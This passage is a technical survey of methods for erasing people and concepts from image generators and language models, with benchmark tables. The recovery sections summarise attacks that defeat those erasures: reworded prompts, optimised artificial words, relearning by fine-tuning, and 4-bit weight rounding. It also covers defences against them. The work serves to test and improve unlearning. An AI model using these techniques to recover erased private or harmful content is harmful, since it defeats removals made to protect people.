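The similar name recovers only to $(0.60, 0.31)$, the protected name drifts to $(0.98, 0.6)$, and the erased name keeps 18.5% of its strength. No table could meet all three goals, because $(1, 0)$ is a weighted sum of the two protected vectors, and any linear operation that leaves both of them unchanged must also leave $(1, 0)$ unchanged. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves far more room, but the conflict returns as more names are protected or as those names get closer to the erased one.

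### Many people at once

MACE (mass concept erasure) is a 2024 method by Shilin Lu and colleagues for erasing long lists of people. It deals with two problems that UCE leaves open. The first is that the text encoder mixes information between words, so the words after "Obama" in a prompt also carry traces of him. MACE recalculates the attention weights so that these other words stop passing the traces on. It then uses a segmentation program to find the person in generated pictures, and trains a separate small set of added weights for each person to suppress the name's influence in that area. Adding up dozens of these sets would make them interfere with one another, so MACE calculates one combined change that reproduces each set's effect on its own person.

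#### The celebrity benchmark

The MACE paper also introduced the benchmark that most later studies of faces use. In the version that Farashah and colleagues ran, five prompt templates produce 250 pictures of the erased people and 2,500 pictures of 100 other celebrities. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source recognition program, then names the face in each picture. If $A_e$ is the share of correct names for erased people and $A_r$ the share for everyone else, the overall score is the harmonic mean

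$$H = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-A_e} + \dfrac{1}{A_r}}.$$

A model that erases perfectly but also loses half of the other celebrities scores 67%. Even without editing, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores only 89.8% on the other celebrities.

The benchmark counts a picture with no face as a successful erasure, because the detector can't identify anyone in it. Farashah and colleagues therefore also measured how often the detector found any face in pictures generated for erased people. It found one more than 98% of the time with UCE, but only 66% to 74% of the time with ESD. This difference fits how the methods work, since UCE redirects the name to a chosen substitute, while ESD only pushes the model away from what the name used to produce. Speech generators had a similar problem when training gave them nothing to produce in place of the forgotten voice.

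Two other weaknesses are harder to correct. The detector outputs only the closest match, so a face that still strongly resembles the erased person counts as erased if it resembles someone else slightly more. The detector also recognises only celebrities, so the benchmark cannot test the removal of a private person.

#### Results for 1 to 50 people

TEA, Farashah and colleagues' own method, retrains only the text encoder. A second network tries to tell prompts that contain the person's name from similar prompts without it, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector recognised erased people less than 1% of the time, whether the researchers had removed one, five or ten. It recognised the other celebrities 89.7% of the time after one removal and 82.6% after ten. At least 96.8% of the pictures meant to show erased people still contained a face,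 so missing faces explain little of TEA's success.

Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, removed up to 50 people from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method, GRACE, finds the main directions in which the network's representations vary when it draws a person. It trains small added modules to change mostly those directions, and switches each module on only when the picture contains a strong enough signal along them. SPEED, one of the methods they compared it with, edits weights directly, and Co-Erasing trains on pictures as well as text. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector recognised the right person:

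| Method | 10 erased: erased people | 10 erased: others | 50 erased: erased people | 50 erased: others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited model | 89.8% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 90.1% |
| MACE | 1.6% | 86.4% | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 1.7% | 86.9% | 3.2% | 79.4% |
| SPEED | 1.8% | 87.8% | 4.3% | 81.2% |
| GRACE | 1.5% | 88.7% | 3.3% | 83.0% |

All four methods removed nearly everyone on the list, but removing more people did more damage to images of other celebrities. GRACE preserved those images best, although MACE and Co-Erasing were slightly better at erasing 50 people. These scores don't distinguish between outputs that show a stranger's face and outputs that show no face.

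Removing people also degraded the generator's ordinary pictures. Gong and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is zero when they match. For captions of everyday scenes, the FID between the original model's pictures and the edited model's was 37.6 after MACE had removed ten people and 62.3 after it had removed 50. With GRACE, it was 22.5 and 32.1. If a provider handled removal requests every week, its generator would therefore get gradually worse for everyone.

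The ranking of methods also depends on the test. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) reports that UCE was the strongest eraser among the existing methods when ten celebrities were erased at once, but Farashah and colleagues found that UCE became less specific as the number of removals grew.

### Erasing one of two people in a picture

When a prompt names two people and only one has asked for removal, the methods described so far tend to change the whole picture. GLoCE, from 2025, is designed to change only the part that shows the erased person. It adds a small module to the image network for each erased person, with a gate that controls which patches of the image the module changes. The developer sets the gate to stay closed for similar people. The method makes image generation about 20% slower.

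Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, noticed that GLoCE could still harm concepts close to the erased one. Their own method, NLCE, first searches a large list of Wikipedia titles for the nearest neighbours of the name. It then multiplies the weights for keys and values by

$$P = (I - \beta P_F) + \gamma\,P_N P_F,$$

where $P_F$ picks out the directions of the erased name and $P_N$ those of its neighbours. The first part weakens the erased name. The second takes whatever the name shared with its neighbours and puts some of it back.

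Traces of the person may survive this edit, so NLCE runs the network twice at each denoising step. The first run maps the patches that still respond to the name. In the second run, NLCE reduces the name's influence on those patches and sets the representations of strongly responding patches to zero.

Shi and colleagues tested the methods with prompts of the form "an image of A and B", where A was the one person to erase. The detector then looked for both people:

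| Method | Anna Kendrick erased: she / companion | Elon Musk erased: he / companion | Bill Clinton erased: he / companion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ESD-x | 0.7% / 61.3% | 26.7% / 57.3% | 4.0% / 46.0% |
| ESD-u | 0.7% / 22.7% | 0.7% / 39.3% | 0.0% / 14.7% |
| UCE | 0.0% / 58.0% | 2.0% / 56.7% | 0.0% / 58.7% |
| MACE | 10.0% / 78.0% | 0.0% / 70.7% | 8.0% / 65.3% |
| GLoCE | 1.3% / 94.7% | 0.7% / 95.3% | 0.0% / 95.3% |
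| NLCE | 0.0% / 94.0% | 0.0% / 93.3% | 1.3% / 96.7% |

When ESD-u erased Clinton, the person next to him became unrecognisable about 85% of the time. ESD-u changes layers that don't take the text as direct input, which seems to be a poor way to erase one person when a prompt names two.

GLoCE and NLCE did about equally well. The percentages are all multiples of two-thirds of a point, which suggests 150 pictures per test, so most gaps between the two methods amount to one to three pictures. SLD, an older technique that steers each denoising step away from the name without changing any weights, also kept the companion recognisable 92% to 95% of the time.

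NLCE had a clearer advantage with flowers and dogs, where the categories look more alike. After each method was used to erase camellias, a classifier still recognised them in 92% of GLoCE's pictures but only 12% of NLCE's. NLCE also preserved the other flowers better.

### Damage to other faces

All faces share many features, and the vector for a famous name probably encodes some of them. Deleting everything in the vector could therefore damage the model's images of people who have little to do with the person being erased.

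Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, start from an existing method called AdaVD. It leaves the weights unchanged and works on the value vectors $v$ in cross-attention while the model draws. When $v$ is similar enough to the erased person's value vector $t$, AdaVD subtracts the component of $v$ along $t$. Their own method, CARE, subtracts the component along a different direction. It collects the value vectors of $M$ other people as the rows of a table $B$ and calculates

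$$d = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\Bigr)^{-1} t.$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the other people share. A large $\gamma$ makes $d$ point in almost the same direction as $t$, which makes the method nearly equivalent to AdaVD, while a small $\gamma$ protects the other people more.

The vectors from the earlier example show the trade-off. Take $t = (1, 0)$, one protected person at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, and assume that the edit applies in full to both people. Subtracting along $t$ removes the erased person completely but shifts the protected person by 0.8. Subtracting along the CARE direction, $d = (2.33, -2)$, shifts the protected person by only 0.22 but leaves the erased person with a vector of length 0.65.

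#### Bruce Lee and Marilyn Monroe

Upman and colleagues removed one celebrity at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured erasure with the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches the name. For the unedited model, this score was 30.8 for Bruce Lee and 27.7 for Marilyn Monroe. To measure damage, they calculated the FID between each other celebrity's pictures before and after the edit:

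| Erased person and method | CLIP score, erased person | FID, Lee | FID, Monroe | FID, Melania Trump | FID, Anne Hathaway | FID, Tom Cruise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lee, MACE | 25.0 | – | 74.8 | 68.8 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| Lee, AdaVD | 20.7 | – | 6.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| Lee, CARE | 18.4 | – | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Monroe, MACE | 19.5 | 76.2 | – | 71.1 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| Monroe, AdaVD | 19.9 | 7.9 | – | 4.5 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
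| Monroe, CARE | 17.7 | 5.9 | – | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

MACE changed everybody's pictures about ten times as much as AdaVD did, and CARE changed them even less than AdaVD while erasing more. The figures for the older methods come from the AdaVD paper, so differences between the two groups' runs could explain part of the gap. But Upman and colleagues also ran AdaVD themselves in a smaller test on Bruce Lee. CARE again erased him better (17.2 compared with 19.0) and preserved Tom Cruise better (an FID of 6.5 compared with 11.7).

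A changed picture can still show the right person. After MACE removed Lee, the CLIP scores for Monroe, Trump and Hathaway stayed within half a point of their original values despite the high FIDs. The score for Cruise fell from 31.1 to 28.1, so he may have become less recognisable.

The damage doesn't clearly follow facial resemblance either. When AdaVD removed Monroe, the pictures of the two men changed more than those of the two women. The affected pictures may share something other than facial structure, such as the look of film stills, but it is hard to tell with only four other people per test.

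When Upman and colleagues erased a third person, Melania Trump, CARE again improved on AdaVD overall but did slightly more damage to images of Anne Hathaway. They attribute the extra damage to an overlap between Trump's vector and those of the people they wanted to keep.

Surprisingly, protecting people who resembled Bruce Lee made him harder to erase and did more damage to Cruise. Lee's CLIP score fell only to 22.9, compared with 17.2 when the protected people did not resemble him. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.1 or less shielded the protected people so strongly that Lee's score stayed at about 30, which means the model still drew him. A developer who wants to remove a woman and keep her look-alike sister therefore can't just add the sister to the protected list.

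#### Look-alikes, videos and edits that target nobody

The celebrity benchmark may understate the danger to look-alikes, because its 100 preserved celebrities are a varied group. Dog breeds are a harder test. When Shi and colleagues used MACE to erase ten breeds, a classifier recognised the remaining breeds only 1.5% of the time. When Gong and colleagues used MACE to erase ten celebrities, the other celebrities were still recognised 86.4% of the time. NLCE kept the remaining breeds recognisable 91.9% of the time, but the erased breeds were also still recognisable 26.8% of the time.

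Video generators show the same conflict. VideoEraser moves the text vectors of a prompt away from the directions of the erased name. Wang and colleagues used it on CogVideoX to remove one celebrity at a time. Donald Trump remained recognisable in only 3.0% of his videos, but accuracy for celebrities who were not targets was 52.1%, compared with an average of about 63% for the unedited model, a loss of roughly 11 percentage points. Recognition rates for the five erased people varied widely, from 3% to 42%.

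Erasing other content can also unintentionally stop a model from depicting specific people. In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) generated images of 110 celebrities using versions of Stable Diffusion from which various methods had erased nudity. The versions edited with MACE and Co-Erasing failed to reproduce the celebrities' appearance. With Han and Li's own method, a detector still recognised 90.7%.

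### Tests on newer generators

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Newer open generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, have no separate cross-attention layers, and text and picture influence each other in every block. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) explains that ESD, UCE and similar methods do not apply directly to these generators because they lack those layers. UCE can calculate its edit in advance in the older design because each cross-attention layer receives the same vector for a name whatever the picture looks like. In the newer design, the vector changes as the picture develops.

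Researchers have adapted many of the methods anyway, but have mostly tested them on concepts other than faces. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) compares versions of ESD, UCE and MACE for FLUX.1-dev on nudity, objects and artistic styles. Gong and colleagues tested GRACE on SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell only for nudity. Farashah and colleagues moved their text encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to FLUX.1-dev without further training, which worked because the two generators use encoders of the same design. They tested the transferred encoders on nudity, not faces.

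Grebe and colleagues tested faces on FLUX, removing Albert Einstein or Angela Merkel and checking whether the model could still draw other public figures. Their method, GEM, builds on an earlier one called EraseFlow. EraseFlow records the steps the original model takes to draw a harmless prompt, then trains the model to take the same steps when given the erased name. GEM also trains the model away from the steps the name would normally produce. In the comparison most favourable to GEM, other celebrities were recognisable 74.67% of the time, compared with 16.67% for EraseFlow, itself a leading method on FLUX. Wang and colleagues' video experiments also used fairly recent models. None of these studies tested removing a face from the newer FLUX.2.

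### When the user supplies a photograph

Many generators accept a picture along with the prompt. In image-to-image generation, the program adds noise to the user's picture and starts denoising from there. In simplified form, the starting point is

$$x_{\text{start}} = (1-s)\,x_{\text{photo}} + s\,n,$$

where $n$ is random noise and the strength $s$ lies between 0 and 1. At a strength of 0.5, much of the face is still present in the starting point. The model only has to clean it up, which takes a general skill at drawing faces and no knowledge of the person's name.

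Han and Li tested this situation with nudity. They gave the edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 a starting picture and the prompt "a photo of a naked person", with the strength set to 0.5. When the person in the starting picture was clothed, 87.2% of the pictures from the ESD model and 91.0% of those from the MACE model contained no nudity. When the person was naked, these figures fell to 12.4% and 8.4%, so the erasure did little to remove nudity that was already in the starting picture.

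ForceForget, Han and Li's own method, kept 96.4% of the pictures free of nudity even then. It has the model generate pictures, scores them with a nudity classifier, and uses reinforcement learning to raise the score. A developer could try the same approach with a face recogniser in place of the classifier. But the prompt in this test still named the erased concept, which could have triggered what the model had learned. Someone who uploads a photograph of a woman can type "a person on a beach" without naming her.

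Systems such as MYSTIQUE supply the face as identity vectors instead of a starting picture. TEA would have no effect on them, since it changes only the text encoder. UCE changes how the model processes text vectors, but identity vectors usually enter through separate weights. As with a cloned voice, the generator would have to recognise the face to block it.

GUIDE, which Juwon Seo and colleagues published in 2024, comes closest to this. It needs one photograph and no name. It works on a generator that draws a face from a list of numbers, called a latent code, and takes no text. GUIDE first finds the code $w$ that reproduces the face in the photograph. If $m$ is the average code, the difference $w - m$ describes what sets this person apart, and GUIDE picks a replacement on the other side of the average:

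$$w' = m - k\,\frac{w-m}{\lVert w-m\rVert},$$

where $k$ sets the distance. It then fine-tunes the generator so that $w$ and nearby codes produce the face that used to belong to $w'$, while codes farther away keep their own faces. Including the nearby codes matters because another photograph of the same person would lead to a slightly different code.

Unlike ESD, this method gives the generator a specific face to draw instead. But it relies on a compact space of codes in which one person occupies a small region. A diffusion model that accepts photographs would have to learn the whole range of identity vectors that a woman's photographs can produce across ages, angles and lighting, and still be able to draw her sister from a photograph.

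## How erased people are recovered

Researchers test whether a model still holds information about a removed person by rewording questions, searching for unusual inputs, training the model further, compressing its weights or examining its internal activity. The less information the tester supplies, the more a successful recovery proves. If a model gives out a phone number that wasn't in the question, the number must have come from the model, but if a tester feeds in 25 photographs of a man and the model then draws him, his face may have come from the photographs.

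### Asking in other words

Rewording a question takes no more access than an ordinary user has. Mahmood and colleagues removed well-known people from Llama 3.1 8B, then asked about them in ways that often left out the usual name. These questions succeeded 63.9% of the time on the original model and 20.2% on the edited one:

| Way of asking | Original model | After removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct request for a profile | 77.1% | 12.9% |
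| Nickname or other alias | 88.9% | 22.5% |
| Description | 69.7% | 21.3% |
| Clue about a relationship | 79.0% | 15.5% |
| Masked name | 40.0% | 21.7% |
| Another language | 84.5% | 32.8% |
| Pressure to answer | 69.7% | 34.1% |
| Several turns of conversation | 41.9% | 23.5% |
| Mixed questions | 39.8% | 5.0% |

The edit clearly reached beyond the names, but about a third of the questions still worked when they were in another language or pressed the model to answer. Four other unlearning methods did much worse, with the questions succeeding 54% to 75% of the time. Three of those rates are higher than the original model's, and unlearning cannot have taught the models anything new about these people. The score must therefore depend partly on something other than what a model knows, such as how freely it guesses from clues in the question. Mahmood and colleagues had no comparison model trained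 without texts about these people, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 20% is guesswork.

If a model correctly answers a question that doesn't give the answer away, that is strong evidence that the removal was incomplete. Failing to get a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the removal worked, because nobody can try every question. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of RMU, a method that disturbs a model's representations of the unwanted material. RMU withstood many automated attacks, but people got around it with prompts they wrote by hand.

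### Searching for an input that brings back a face

An image generator can take text vectors that match no real word as input. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) used a program to find vectors of this kind that made edited models draw what their developers had erased. They assumed the attacker has example pictures and can read the model's weights but not change them.

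They tested all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. For each method, a recognition program looked for Brad Pitt or Angelina Jolie in 500 pictures per person. It recognised them 90.9% of the time in the unedited model's pictures. The table averages the results for the two actors:

| Method | Recognised when the prompt used the name | Recognised when it used the artificial word |
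|---|---:|---:|
| ESD | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Ablating Concepts | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative Prompt | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| SLD | 5.0% | 72.3% |

Across the seven methods, recognition rose from 8.2% to 65.6% on average. (The paper's text gives 67.1%, which doesn't match its table.) The researchers had to adapt the search before it worked on Negative Prompt and SLD, which leave the weights unchanged. In the few other cases where the search failed, the edited models could also generate poor images from prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

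Pham and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly filter inputs. As further evidence, they report that an artificial word for Van Gogh's style, found using an edited model, also produced the style in the original model. They think the editing only moved the style to a different word. But the word might describe the style in a way that works in both models, so this result doesn't settle whether they are right.

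Farashah and colleagues ran more recent attacks on models from which they had erased ten celebrities. The attackers had full access to the weights, again without changing them. One attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, optimises the prompt for each picture, and the other, Ring-A-Bell, builds prompts that should evoke the erased person:

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded | Ring-A-Bell succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
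| ESD | 92% | 16.0% |
| UCE | 76% | 8.4% |
| GLoCE | 38% | 14.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 0.0% |
| DES | 6% | 1.2% |
| TEA | 4% | 0.8% |

The UnlearnDiffAtk results come from 50 pictures per method, so TEA's lead over AdvUnlearn and DES is a single picture. GLoCE's result is more informative because the detector recognised only 5.2% of the erased people with ordinary prompts, so a test without attacks would have missed most of the weakness.

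AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA all retrain the text encoder, and both attacks have to pass their prompts through it. TEA, however, leaves the image network unchanged. The result therefore shows that these celebrities are hard to recover through the altered encoder, but the image network may still be able to generate them as well as before.

### Unfinished pictures and added noise

A model that resists one kind of attack can be vulnerable to another. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports several tests on the same edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tests covered ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, but no people.

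In one test, the original model drew the first 10 of 50 steps of a picture, and the edited model finished it. In another, the edited model worked from the ordinary prompt while the researchers added extra random noise at every step. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept, and the last column gives its accuracy on unrelated concepts:

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Artificial word | Unfinished picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
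|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

STEREO trains a model against inputs found by an earlier search. It resisted the artificial words but often completed the unfinished pictures. Task Vector trains a model to draw the concept and then reverses that change in the weights. It resisted both but was weaker against noise.

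Unfinished pictures and uploaded photographs already contain some of the concept the model is supposed to have lost. Noise contains none of it, so the concept's return in the test that starts from noise is better evidence that the edited model can still draw it. However, the researchers kept the best match from several attempts, which inflates the noise results somewhat.

The three methods that best resisted the artificial words also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Some of their resistance may therefore come from making the model worse at drawing in general.

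The researchers also blanked out part of a picture of the erased concept and had each model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method, but it examined the whole picture, including the part left visible, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the models drew.

### Training the model further

An attacker who can change the weights can try to recover erased facts by retraining the model. Deeb and Roger retrain it on some of the erased facts and test it on others, so that the retraining doesn't teach it the answers to the test. Guo and colleagues did the same with facts about athletes.

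They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If removal is complete, the final weights give no clue to which year is correct. Let $\theta$ be the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ the weights afterward and $Y$ the correct answer. The requirement is

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

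Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They divide the erased facts into five groups of 157, retrain the unlearned model on four groups and give it multiple-choice questions about the fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so a correct answer about the fifth group should come from information still in the weights. Their measure is

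$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

With all three unlearning methods tested, the recovery rate was at least 88% for facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, such as dates of historical events and answers to exam questions. Much of the information came back even when the unlearning had been aggressive enough to badly damage the model's other abilities.

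#### Birthdays of invented people

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people, then tried to remove those birth years. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, accuracy after the attack must also have been below 35% for those two. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, and a model never trained on these birth years reached up to 31.2% after the same attack, so by this test the two methods had removed nearly everything.

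The contrast is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse.

The attack can also recover information that a model hides only for certain people. To test this, the researchers trained the first half of a model's layers on birthdays to 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. If a model hid each fact in a different place, however, training on some facts might not expose the rest.

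#### Celebrities who return by accident

An image model can regain an erased face without anyone trying to restore it. Users often fine-tune a downloaded generator on their own pictures, and *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that this can bring back erased concepts. After MACE had erased ten celebrities and the model was fine-tuned on 50 pictures, a detector recognised them 16% of the time. In another run, 20 training steps on 250 pictures gave a rate of 12%. The rate rose with more pictures or more steps.

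The erased concept can even appear when the prompt doesn't mention it. In the same study, after MACE had erased cars from a model, the model generated a car when prompted for an airplane.

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that light fine-tuning also restored high-quality images of objects erased with ESD and UCE. Such results are harder to interpret when the fine-tuning images show the erased object, since the model could be learning it again.

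### Rounding the weights

Many people round a language model's weights so that it fits on a smaller computer. This process, called *quantization*, replaces each weight $w$ with a nearby value from a short list. With evenly spaced values a distance $\Delta$ apart, the rounded weight is

$$q(w) = \Delta \cdot \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right).$$

If the rounding step $\Delta$ is 0.1 and unlearning has changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both versions round to 0.5 and the change disappears. Small changes are more likely to survive rounding to 8 bits, which allows 256 possible values, than rounding to 4 bits, which allows 16.

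*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. On average, the unlearned models retained 21% of the material they were supposed to forget, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Gradient ascent seemed to be an exception only because it had destroyed the model's general usefulness.

Rounding adds no information about a person, so whatever comes back must still have been in the weights. A retrained reference model provides a further check, because rounding should not make it better at reproducing texts it never trained on. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) included such a model in tests on MUSE, a benchmark for removing texts. On one of MUSE's measures of what a model still retains, the scores were:

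| Model | Full precision | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 99.7 | 94.0 |
| Retrained without the texts | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| NPO with protection for other text | 0.0 | 49.2 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 71.3 |
| MASC, the new method | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The reference model scores above zero because it can predict some of the material without having trained on it. A score of zero therefore suggests that a model is suppressing the right answer.

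#### Why small changes disappear

Small changes to many weights should survive rounding better than the example of 0.52 and 0.54 suggests. If the weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, raising all of them by $\delta$ pushes a fraction $\delta/\Delta$ of them past a rounding boundary. Each of these jumps by $\Delta$, so the average change is still

$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta = \delta.$$

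*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) traces the problem to how unlearning programs store weights during training. Many use a 16-bit format in which the gap between permitted values is larger for larger weights. Near 0.6 the gap is about 0.004, so an update of 0.0001 has no effect. Near 0.001 the gap is small enough that the same update changes the weight.

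This storage setting leaves between 83% and 95% of the trained weights unchanged. Most of the surviving changes are close to zero, where some 4-bit formats have a wide gap between representable values and round them away. The code behind the MUSE results in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* uses this setting, so some of the failures may come from a software default that developers could change rather than from the unlearning objectives.

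### Looking inside the model

Someone who can read a model's output probabilities or internal representations can look for traces of a removed person that never appear in its answers. Mahmood and colleagues used a ratio that compares the probability of words associated with the person in the edited model and in the original. After they used ERUF on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the removed people's names appeared in only 3.3% of its answers, but the ratio was 11.0. A DeepSeek model of the same size never used the names and had a ratio of 6.2. In Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, the ratio was below 0.04.

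A high ratio does not show that anyone could extract a fact, since multiplying an original probability of 0.01% by 11 raises it only to 0.11%. The result also depends on how much of the answer the researchers examine. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability fell by 95.6% over the first ten steps of an answer, but a related measure over 30 steps fell by only 30.8%. The longer measure may be unreliable, since the original model scored hundreds of times lower on it than three of the other unlearned models.

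Mahmood and colleagues also compared representations of prompts before and after removal. Representations of prompts about the removed people moved 5.9 times as far as those of harmless prompts. The edit was therefore fairly selective, but a representation can move far without losing the information it carried.

Failing to find a trace is also weak evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models have low accuracy even though attackers can still extract the information. A probe can miss facts stored in the weights that the model doesn't retrieve for a particular prompt.

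### Does a search find a face or create it?

The artificial words that made the model draw Brad Pitt again come from textual inversion, a technique designed to make a generator draw subjects that are new to it. For example, a user supplies pictures of her cat, and the program finds a word that makes the model draw it. The search can therefore succeed even if the model never learned the subject. A strong enough search might make a model draw a man whose photographs were never in its training data.

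This is the main objection to recovery tests that optimise an input from example pictures. The best answer is to run the same attack on a reference model retrained without the person. If $R$ is the attack's success rate, the evidence for remaining information is the difference

$$R(\text{unlearned model}) - R(\text{reference model}).$$

Suppose the attack produces a recognisable Brad Pitt 66% of the time on the edited model. If it also does so 60% of the time on a model that never trained on his pictures, erasure has left very little of him behind. If it does so only 5% of the time on the untrained-on-him model, most of what the attack recovered was still in the edited model.

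Retraining a large generator takes a lot of compute. As a control that takes less, a tester can run the search for people who were absent from the training data and check whether the model draws them as faithfully as it draws erased people. The tester would need a program that compares any two faces, rather than the usual celebrity detector.

Pham and colleagues ran two controls of this kind. In the first, they searched for film characters in the unedited Stable Diffusion. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in a large collection of training pictures, while Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 appear rarely or not at all. The search worked significantly worse for the two rare characters. In the second, they trained two small models on handwritten digits and left all the zeros out of one model's training data. The search again worked worse for the missing digit.

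Both results suggest that the search depends partly on what a model has learned. However, the paper shows only example pictures for these controls, with no success rates, and neither control involved real people. A human face may also be easier to build from scratch than a missing digit, because the generator has learned from many other faces. The controls therefore weaken the objection but do not show how much of the 65.6% recognition rate came from memory.

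The text experiments have better controls. Deeb and Roger also attacked a model that had never trained on the invented birthdays, and the MUSE experiment also rounded the weights of a retrained model. The developers of NULLs, the language models built for removal, compared relearning of the Harry Potter books with a model that had never trained on them. Neither Farashah and colleagues nor *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* compared their attacks with a retrained model or with subjects missing from the training data. Testing an attack on people missing from the training data needs no retraining, so the compute that retraining takes is a poor reason to omit that test.

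### Defences against recovery

Using the attack during removal is one way to resist optimised inputs. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a cycle in which a program searches for inputs that still evoke the concept, trains the model against them, and searches again. AdvUnlearn takes this approach and needs about 15 hours of training, while TEA, which never searches for attacks, takes about five seconds.

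TEA changes the encoder's output for every word in the prompt. When Farashah and colleagues changed the output only for the words that named the erased concept, in a test on nudity, the success rate of one attack rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. A prompt's other words can therefore carry enough information to undo an edit.

The target that a method trains toward also matters. *AEGIS* (2026) argues that ESD's target removes some examples of a concept but leaves others that an attacker can find. AEGIS searches for the centre of the concept, where successful attacks tend to lie, and uses it to guide the erasure. The paper reports that this makes UnlearnDiffAtk succeed less often.

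TEA's results are weaker on newer generators. Across three sets of attack prompts for nudity, its average failure rate was 1.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 7.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 24.5% on FLUX.1-dev. The FLUX test reused encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the detector sometimes labeled clothed people as naked. A second program, which checked for sexually explicit pictures, flagged 16.5% of the results for the worst set and under 1% for the other two. Farashah and colleagues did not report attacks on erased celebrities in either newer generator. In October 2026, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* cited evidence that many erasure methods still leave traces of what they removed.

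For language models, defences against rounding have made the clearest progress. After rounding to 4 bits, MASC scored below the retrained model on three of the four MUSE measures and about one point above it on the fourth. On one of those three, its score rose from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the retrained model's 35.4. *KUDA* (2026), which changes a model's internal representations, reports that knowledge did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits, though rounding to 4 bits reduced general ability somewhat.

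Recovery through further training is harder to prevent. RepNoise adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make that material hard to relearn. Deeb and Roger tried many training settings on a model that RepNoise's developers supplied, and eventually recovered as much as they could get from the original model. They also note that another defence, TAR, fails when an attacker trains only a small set of weights. The TEA paper excludes attackers who change the weights and leaves that problem to future work.

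### When suppression is enough

Suppression may be enough for a hosted service, where users send requests to a model on the company's computers. Users can't read the weights, retrain the model or swap its text encoder, and the company can watch for repeated attempts and block them. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they caution that developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach, because no one can test every possible prompt.

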